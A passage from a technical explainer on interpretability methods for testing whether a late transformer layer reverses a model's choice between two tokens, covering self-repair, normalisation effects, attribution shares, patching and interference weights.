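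Self-repair can also hide a real reversal. Suppose a layer near the end takes the margin from +3 to −1 and later layers leave it there. If we remove the layer and later layers make up for 80 percent of its −4, the margin is 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, and B still wins. The layer did reverse the total in the original run, but later layers can produce most of the same change without it. This can happen with any component except the last MLP.

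### How self-repair works for single heads

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and measured the effects on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

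Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, later components more than made up for the loss, and the correct token's logit rose after the head was removed. We therefore can't infer from an average over prompts whether A would return on a given prompt.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If nothing else follows the head, the change in a logit is

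change = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × (change in direct contribution).

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes s/s′ equal to 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, the normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, and they caution that it is only a rough indication.

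The same formula applies to a margin, with the margin in place of the logit. If A leads by 1 nat, the first term shrinks to +0.02 and the margin falls by 0.49, almost the full amount. The normalisation therefore hides much of a head's effect on one token's score but very little of its effect on a close decision between two tokens.

Much of the rest comes from individual MLP neurons. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that made up for most of the loss on each token. Usually this neuron had been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the removal, although the MLP as a whole almost always raised that logit. No neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so a neuron's role on one prompt is a poor guide to its role on the next.

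Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may respond to whatever error remains in the current guess. If one head is removed, its task is still undone when the stream reaches a later head, which then performs it. The backup heads in the name task fit this idea, because on other text they copy names even when no other head has been removed. Later components don't seem to make up for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, so the idea can't explain every case. Where it holds, if a layer that corrects a wrong answer is removed, a later layer may make the correction instead.

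### How much of the gap normalisation explains

The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm help separate the effect of normalisation from that of later layers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. GPT-2 Small's loss on held-out text was 3.08 afterwards, compared with 3.01 for a copy given the same fine-tuning but with LayerNorm kept.

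The 49 percent discrepancy reported earlier disappears in the model without LayerNorm, so normalisation explains all of it. Fine-tuning did not remove it, because the fine-tuned copy that kept LayerNorm had a discrepancy of 58 percent. But direct contributions and direct effects both hold the outputs of later layers fixed, so this comparison does not measure how a later head or MLP responds to an ablation, which can still happen without LayerNorm.

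Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the result of activation patching without running each replacement. On 480 sentences from the name task, its estimates were no better in the model without LayerNorm, even though LayerNorm was a plausible source of its errors. The remaining errors presumably come from nonlinearity in attention and the MLPs, which also make a layer's total effect differ from its direct contribution.

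The altered models also show how the last MLP can matter without favouring either answer. In GPT-2 Medium, some neurons in this MLP write long vectors that affect every logit nearly equally. They mainly increase LayerNorm's divisor, which makes the model less confident. Replacing their activations with averages raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the one without LayerNorm. Such neurons shrink a margin but, without added constants, do not change its sign.

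### Wrong signs in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* applies per-layer attribution and several kinds of intervention to the same decision. Five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and solved integrals by parts. The researchers collected 3,253 cases, made up of solutions in which the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and correct solutions for comparison. They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and tracked the logit-lens margin of the written sign over the opposite sign.

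A decision counted as late if this margin peaked in the last quarter of the network. Between 70 and 100 percent of the errors were late, depending on the model and task. The margin also peaked late when the sign was correct, except for Gemma on determinants, so a late peak does not indicate an error.

Some of the early peaks were artefacts. In Qwen, the token before the sign often favoured a minus at layer 0, before any layer had added to the stream. That lead disappeared in the middle of the network, and the written sign took a lasting lead only at 95 to 99 percent of the depth. Gemma had a real early preference in layers 5 to 13, which copied minus signs from the preceding text. The researchers found the layer where each margin last became positive, and by that measure 26 of the 703 errors were decided early. This last crossing is also a safer measure than the peak, because the changing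 scale of the logit lens can move a peak.

Removing a single late layer had little effect, except in the final layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Removing five late layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead on determinants by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen, and on integrals by 7.09 in Llama. Each drop was larger than the drop from any of the 40 random sets of five layers. In Mistral-Small and Phi-4, even removing five layers together did very little.

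Phi is the extreme case. On determinants, the wrong sign's median lead was 17.8 logits, and it fell by only 1.34 when the outputs of the fifteen layers that contributed most were replaced with averages. Mean ablation may understate these layers' role because it can preserve a consistent push toward one sign, and Phi answered minus in 88 percent of its errors. Subtracting the direction that separates minus from plus lowered the lead considerably, but seldom enough to change the sign.

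At full strength, this subtraction changed between 4 and 93 percent of the wrong minus signs in new test cases, depending on the model and task. The highest rate was for Llama on integrals (13 of 14), and the two lowest were for Phi, even though its errors were among those that arose most consistently in late layers. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 cases. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from where a model writes the sign whether they could change it there.

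On Llama's determinants, the same subtraction also made 131 of 138 correct minuses wrong, while all 72 correct pluses stayed correct. The direction represents "minus" whether or not a minus is right, so a successful change did not mean that the cause of the error had been found.

Patching gave a similar result. Copying in a layer's average activation from correct solutions repaired almost no errors, while copying in the average from errors made many of Mistral's correct signs wrong. At layers that push towards a minus in every case, the averages from correct and wrong solutions are nearly the same, so replacing one with the other can't remove the push.

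### A sequence of tests

These results suggest an order in which to test a suspected late reversal.

1. Compute the cumulative profile for each prompt separately and record the last crossing, the total just before it and the layer's contribution. Choose the layer to test on one half of the prompts and do the remaining steps on the other half. The sign-error study went further and fixed its layers and pass marks before scoring any new cases.

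2. Check the early lead with a second readout. In models without constants after the normalisation, the logit lens can't serve as a second opinion, but a tuned lens can. If the tuned lens already favours B before the reversal on these prompts but not on similar prompts where A wins, the information behind B was probably in the stream earlier.

3. Remove the layer's attention and MLP separately, once with all later outputs frozen and once with everything recomputed. The difference between the two runs is the response of later layers. For the last MLP there is no such response, and zero ablation only repeats the profile, so the average and resampled outputs are more informative there. Report the share of prompts on which A overtakes B as well as the average change.

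4. Copy the layer's output from a matched prompt, one that differs in a single respect and on which A wins. Then copy in the other direction. If the first copy restores A and the second makes B win, the layer's output carries the difference between the prompts. Copy only the output and not the whole stream, to avoid the problem with layer 27 in the forbidden-word experiment.

5. Repeat the removal and the patching on control layers, preferably ones whose outputs are about as long, and on prompts where the total never reverses. If other layers restore A just as often, the effect is not specific to the layer under test. If removing the layer also makes B overtake A on many ordinary prompts, the model is probably just working badly without it.

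## What a layer's share of the total does and does not mean

A layer can pass all of these tests without determining the answer on its own. Suppose the embedding contributes nothing, and four layers contribute +2.0, +1.5, −4.0 and +1.0 nats to the margin of A over B. The running total reaches +3.5 after the second layer, falls to −0.5 after the third and ends at +0.5. The final sign change happens at the last layer, and the model ranks A above B.

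### Several decisive layers at once

To see how much the last layer matters here, we can take each term out of the sum in turn.

| Term removed | Sum of the rest | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (+2.0) | −1.5 | B |
| Layer 2 (+1.5) | −1.0 | B |
| Layer 3 (−4.0) | +4.5 | A |
| Layer 4 (+1.0) | −0.5 | B |

Without layer 4's contribution, A would lose, but without layer 1's or layer 2's it would lose by more. Layer 4 stands out only because its contribution is added last. If the same amounts had been added in the order +1.0, −4.0, +1.5, +2.0, the final margin would be the same, but the +2.0 would put A back in the lead.

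Removing a layer's contribution from the sum changes the sign of the total whenever the contribution has the same sign as the margin and is larger in magnitude. Close decisions therefore tend to have many layers that are decisive in this sense. With a margin of 0.5, every positive contribution above 0.5 is decisive, while a clear decision, such as one with a margin of 5, may have no decisive layer.

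Even when a decision is clear, more than one set of components can be enough to produce it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and divided it into 46,080 components, which are single MLP neurons and single dimensions ("channels") of attention heads. For each prediction, he searched for a small set of components that still produces the model's token when all the others at that position are set to zero. The median set had eight components, while eight chosen at random never reproduced the token. He also ran the search from two starting points, one using the strongest contributors and one random. In a fifth of the cases where both runs succeeded, the two final sets had no components in common. Either set was enough to produce the token in those cases, so it makes little sense to ask which components the answer depended on.

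The table above is also only arithmetic on the sum and doesn't measure the effect of removing contributors from the model. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 contributors and let the rest of the model recompute, the token's logit fell by 42 to 50 percent of their summed contributions, which he attributes to self-repair.

### Shares of the net and shares of the gross

In the four-layer example, the last layer's +1.0 is 200 percent of the final margin. It is also 22 percent of all the positive contributions (4.5) and 12 percent of all contributions counted without their signs (8.5). A writer could therefore call the same layer dominant based on the first figure or minor based on the third.

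The choice matters far more for single components. Oskin ranked components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, measured relative to the average token, and counted how many were needed to reach 90 percent of the total. The counts are medians over 115 predictions by his model, each with a probability of at least 0.3.

| 90 percent of what | Components needed |
|---|---|
| The net | 53 |
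| All positive contributions | 11,974 |
| All contributions without signs | 23,971 |

In Mistral 7B, the contributions add up to a net of 330, but to about 195,000 when their signs are ignored. Across eighteen models, six that he trained and twelve public ones, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net.

If the net is 1 and the opposing contributions total −7, the positive ones add up to 8. The few dozen largest supply 0.9 of that, and thousands of smaller positive contributions supply the other 7.1, which the opposing ones almost cancel. The net count is small partly because 0.9 is a low target compared with 8. It identifies the largest contributions, but the ones it leaves out are negligible only if they cancel on every prompt of interest.

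One of Oskin's two main arguments for treating them as negligible comes from removing components. In his model, removing a median of 13 top-ranked components changed the prediction, whereas removing random components rarely did. Ranking by signed contribution was also more precise than ranking by size. Removing the top 16 by signed contribution lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other logits, compared with 2.9 times for the top 16 by size. This supports keeping the signs when ranking components, but it doesn't show what to divide by, because the ranking is the same whichever signed total is used.

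The other argument is that the opposing contributions have little to do with the losing token. He collected a hundred pairs of positions per model, in which the last four tokens are the same but the model confidently predicts X at one position and Y at the other. He then examined the negative contributions to X at the position where Y wins. In GPT-2, they were 0.86 times the positive ones. The ratio was 0.88 for another plausible token at that position and 1.01 for a random token. Removing the eight components that most lowered X raised its logit by 1.6, but the same operation raised the other plausible token's logit by 1.8. In every model he tested this way, X still had a positive net score on at least 95 percent of pairs, and it lost because the components supporting Y contributed more.

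He concludes that the opposing mass is a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised. If so, a component that lowers the leading answer's score is usually not promoting another answer.

Keeping the opposing terms is useful for studying reversals, though. A profile that climbs to +2.5 and ends at −0.6 is interesting because of the contributions against B that were outweighed, and a list of the components that account for B's net score leaves them out. Shares of the net are also unstable when the decision is close. A last layer that contributes −3.1 to a final margin of −0.6 has a share of 517 percent. A smaller contribution of −2.6 would leave a margin of −0.1 and raise the share to 2,600 percent.

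Oskin acknowledges a related danger, citing Chen and colleagues, whose ranking of components fell to chance when they divided by a signed total. Their method repeated the division through many layers, so the effect of small totals compounded. Oskin divides only once, and the confident predictions he studies have net totals well away from zero. But the margin between two closely scored answers is near zero, so dividing by it is still risky.

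Copy suppression is harder to fit into his account. McDougall and colleagues showed that head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers particular words because they already occur in the text. This is consistent with the GPT-2 measurements above, because a total over tens of thousands of components can hide what one head does, and the pairs were not chosen so that the losing word had appeared before. Unspecific opposition can also determine which word wins. Removing eight of the components that lowered X made X the output on 8 to 26 percent of pairs, depending on the model, while removing eight that raised Y changed the output on 30 to 72 percent.

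The factor of seven applies to single neurons and channels. Grouping them into larger units lets contributions cancel before they are counted. Treating each attention head as one component cut the median count in his model from 53 to 24. For whole layers, the ratio could be much smaller. It is safest to describe a reversal in nats, not percentages.

### A contribution that is the same on every prompt

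Late layers hold a large share of the direct contributions even when the sign of the decision doesn't reverse. In eleven public models, Oskin found that the last quarter of the layers held 55 to 93 percent of the components needed to reach 90 percent of the net total. A large late contribution should therefore be compared with the same layer's contribution on other prompts.

Suppose the last layer adds −3 to the margin of A over B on every prompt. If the totals before it are spread evenly between −1 and +5, it reverses the decision on half of the prompts. On each of those, removing the −3 would put A back ahead, so the layer passes a removal test. But the layer adds the same amount whatever the prompt is, so whether it reverses a decision depends entirely on whether the earlier layers gave A a lead of less than 3.

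Subtracting the layer's average contribution over many prompts exposes this. The remainder is

c(l) − mean of c(l),

which is zero on every prompt in this example. Subtracting the averages at all layers gives a profile that ends at the margin minus the average margin. Its sign no longer tells us which answer the model prefers. It tells us whether this prompt favours A more than the average prompt does, so it should accompany the ordinary profile and not replace it.

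Matched prompts in which A and B swap roles allow the same separation without a large reference set. In this invented pair, A is the correct answer to the first prompt and B to the second, and every number is A's margin over B.

| | A is right | B is right | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | +2.5 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Last layer | −3.2 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
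| Final margin | −0.7 | −2.5 | −1.6 | +0.9 |

The last layer reverses the sign of the total on both prompts, and the model answers B each time. Half the sum of the two totals is the part that the prompts share, and it contains nearly all of the last layer's contribution. Half the difference between the totals is the part that depends on which answer is right. This part never changes sign, and the last layer reduces it only slightly, from +1.1 to +0.9, so the model does distinguish the two prompts. Deng's D(l), the difference between the margins on paired prompts, removes the shared part in the same way.

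A layer that opposes whichever answer leads would instead contribute, say, −3 when A is right and +3 when B is right, so the shared part would be zero and half the difference would be −3. The swap therefore distinguishes a fixed preference for one word from the kind of suppression that the negative name movers perform.

Constant contributions can be very large. Oskin split each component's activity into its average over positions and its deviation from that average. The averages made up about three quarters of the positive and negative contributions in his main model, about half in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. In one of his five successfully trained copies, four attention channels in layer 1 wrote huge, almost identical vectors at every position, so one or two components seemed to account for an entire prediction. After he subtracted the averages, the number of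 components was 94, similar to the other copies.

The choice of tokens raises a similar problem. When Gemma-2B names Paris as the capital of France, the contributions to the logit of "Paris" are largest in the first and last layers, some positive and some negative. The embedding contributes strongly to the logit, and the first attention sublayer reduces it by an equal amount. This may be because Gemma-2B uses the same matrix for its embeddings and output rows, so each input token's embedding raises that token's own logit and the first layer has to undo this. But that would better explain a high logit for the input token than for "Paris". Either way, a plot of this logit alone suggests that the first and last layers determine the answer.

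If we instead compare "Paris" with other capitals, attention in layer 15 stands out because it raises "Paris" much more than the alternatives. A term that raises every capital by 20 logits has no effect on the choice between them, even if its bar in the plot is tall.

### Writing an answer and choosing it

Layer 15 is credited with "Paris" in that comparison, but the link between France and Paris was already present at another position. Most of the layer's effect comes through one attention head, which reads from the word "France". The largest part of what the head reads there comes from the embedding of "France", before any layer has changed it. The linear map from that embedding through the head to the output also takes the embeddings of other countries to their own capitals. The head is still necessary, because without it this information would not reach the last position. The profile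 at the last position doesn't show that what the head writes there depends on the country in the prompt.

Oskin took a neuron in layer 10 of his model whose output favours the word "around". At layer 8, he added a vector to the stream in the direction that neuron responds to, and the rank of "around" improved from 1,116 to 32. When he repeated this with the neuron's output set to zero, the rank improved only from 981 to 869, so about 90 percent of the improvement had passed through the neuron. The average over twelve such neurons was 86 percent. Direct attribution would credit layer 10 with nearly all of this change, although he had altered only the stream at layer 8.

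A late MLP can play the same role without any intervention. In Feng and colleagues' graph task, a late MLP converted information already in the residual stream into a preference between tokens.

Patching can show that such information is present before the logit lens margin changes. Suppose the margin after layer 20 is +0.1 on a prompt that ends with A and also +0.1 on a matched prompt that ends with B. We copy the stream at the last position from the second prompt into the first and run the remaining layers. If the output changes to B, the copied vector contained information that leads those layers to produce B, although the margin was the same on both prompts. Bhattacharyya and Wein's result for "so" and "yet" suggests the same.

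In one sense, the prompt settles the answer before layer 1, because a transformer computes the same logits every time it receives the same prompt. Copying the streams at all positions right after the embedding would therefore change the answer to B in every matched pair, without showing at which layer the decision forms. Copying only the last position is more informative, because it shows the layer at which that one vector is enough to override what later layers can still read from other positions. Even then, the vector may contain a fact about the prompt that later layers have yet to turn into a preference.

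Another of Oskin's measurements suggests a way to test for translation. For each layer, he fitted a single matrix that predicts the stream after the layer from the stream before it, then applied the matrix to positions he had not used for fitting. In the median layer of his model, the part of the update that the matrix accounted for was 74 percent as long as the full update, or about 55 percent by squared length. When he replaced one layer's entire output with the matrix's prediction, the model still produced the same token a median of 92 percent of the time.

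We could apply this to a last layer that contributes −3 to a margin. If the matrix, fitted on other text, also predicts about −3, then a fixed linear rule applied to the incoming stream explains the reversal. The layer would then be carrying out a standard conversion, even though its contribution varies from prompt to prompt and remains after the average is subtracted. If the matrix predicts a very different value, the layer did something nonlinear with its input, which makes it a better candidate for the place where the choice arose. Oskin's experiments did not look at reversals, so we don't know how often either case occurs.

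### Neurons that change only the scale

A component with almost no direct contribution can still matter. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons in the last MLP, which lower confidence by increasing LayerNorm's divisor. These neurons have large output weights but write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

The paper measures how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation with

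1 − direct effect / total effect,

where the direct effect holds the normalisation's scale fixed. If a neuron's total effect is 0.10 and its direct effect is 0.01, the result is 0.9, so the scale accounts for nine tenths of the effect. The neurons that wrote most into the ignored directions also had the largest effects of this kind, in GPT-2 and in other model families.

Rescaling can't reverse a margin unless the model adds constants after normalising. Without those constants, a neuron with no direct contribution only multiplies the margin by s/s′, the old scale divided by the new one, which is positive. If the scale grows from 10 to 16, a margin of +2 shrinks to +1.25, and A goes from about 7.4 times as probable as B to about 3.5 times. The same factor applies to every pair of tokens, so the ranking of tokens doesn't change. This agrees with the paper's finding that entropy neurons affect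 the model's confidence but not the token it predicts.

Real neurons do not write exactly at right angles to the readout direction, so a small contribution along it could still change the sign of a margin that is almost zero. The argument also applies only to neurons in the last MLP. A neuron that lengthened the stream earlier would shrink the other components of the normalised copy that later sublayers receive, which could change what those sublayers write and so change the sign.

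Entropy neurons can make a late layer look as if it opposes an answer. If they increase the norm of the residual stream, the probability of a leading answer falls in a logit-lens plot even when the layer adds nothing against that answer. The cumulative profile doesn't show this fall because it divides every layer's contribution by the same final normalization scale.

Removing LayerNorm disables these neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that the removal also made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. The average gap between the two rose from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020). Disabling the neurons may explain part of this, but removing LayerNorm also changes much else about the model.

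### Opposing terms with and without a function

A late contribution against the leading answer may correct a common error, or it may be an accident of how the model packs many associations into one stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied such accidents in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a transformer with one layer and no normalisation, then rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections, such as those from the current token to the logit of a possible next token. The 4,096 tokens share a stream of 256 dimensions, so training can't change one connection without also changing others.

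For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The attention path raises "ely" most, and the MLP path raises "ATION" most. "E" doesn't rank first on any path, but it scores fairly high on all of them, so it has the highest total.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove it. If a connection adds an amount a to the logit of a token with probability p, its effectiveness is the average of

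½ × p × (1 − p) × a².

Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effect of 0.105. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, the effect is 0.00005, about two thousand times smaller. The connection to "utions" is large and harmful, but it does little damage because other paths keep "utions" so improbable that the connection is only about a thousandth as effective as the strongest connections from "IN".

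The formula also shows how a reversal can be real but unimportant. If A and B both have tiny probabilities, an accidental term may easily change the sign of the margin between them, and training does little to prevent this. Any claim that a late layer reversed their order should therefore include the final probabilities of A and B.

In a random sample of 7,765 connections in a one-layer model, 47.6 percent lowered the loss on average. The total benefit of the helpful connections was about 13 times the total damage of the harmful ones. Moderately effective connections included both helpful and harmful ones, but in each family the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. If larger models are similar, interference alone would seldom explain a late contribution of −3 nats between two plausible answers, because training would have reduced such a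 harmful effect. It could more easily explain a contribution of −0.1 that reverses a margin of +0.05. However, a one-layer model can't be used to test whether interference is stronger in the late layers of a deep network.

Opposing terms can also add up to a useful constant. One feature in the model received information about token position by two routes, directly and through attention. Both inputs varied a lot from position to position, but when one rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993, so their sum hardly changed. Someone who looked at only one route would conclude that the feature depends strongly on position.

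Oskin's explanation is that the opposing mass keeps the stream organised, which would give it a function too. His experiments mostly rule out other explanations. The mass carries no special signal about the losing token, as described above, and doesn't seem to store information for later tokens. When Oskin kept only the components that carried a prediction and removed the rest at that position, predictions of the next 16 to 512 tokens worsened about as much as when he kept an equally large random set. The mass may still keep the stream organised, but interference would also be spread over thousands of components and favour no particular answer.

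We can test whether a late layer's opposition has a function by removing the part that lowers the leading answer and checking whether the loss rises on a large sample of ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues ran this kind of test on L10H7, and the loss did rise. Turner and colleagues found that a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and that it takes a great deal of data to tell which it does on average. So a layer that overturns a right answer on one prompt may be doing something that usually helps.
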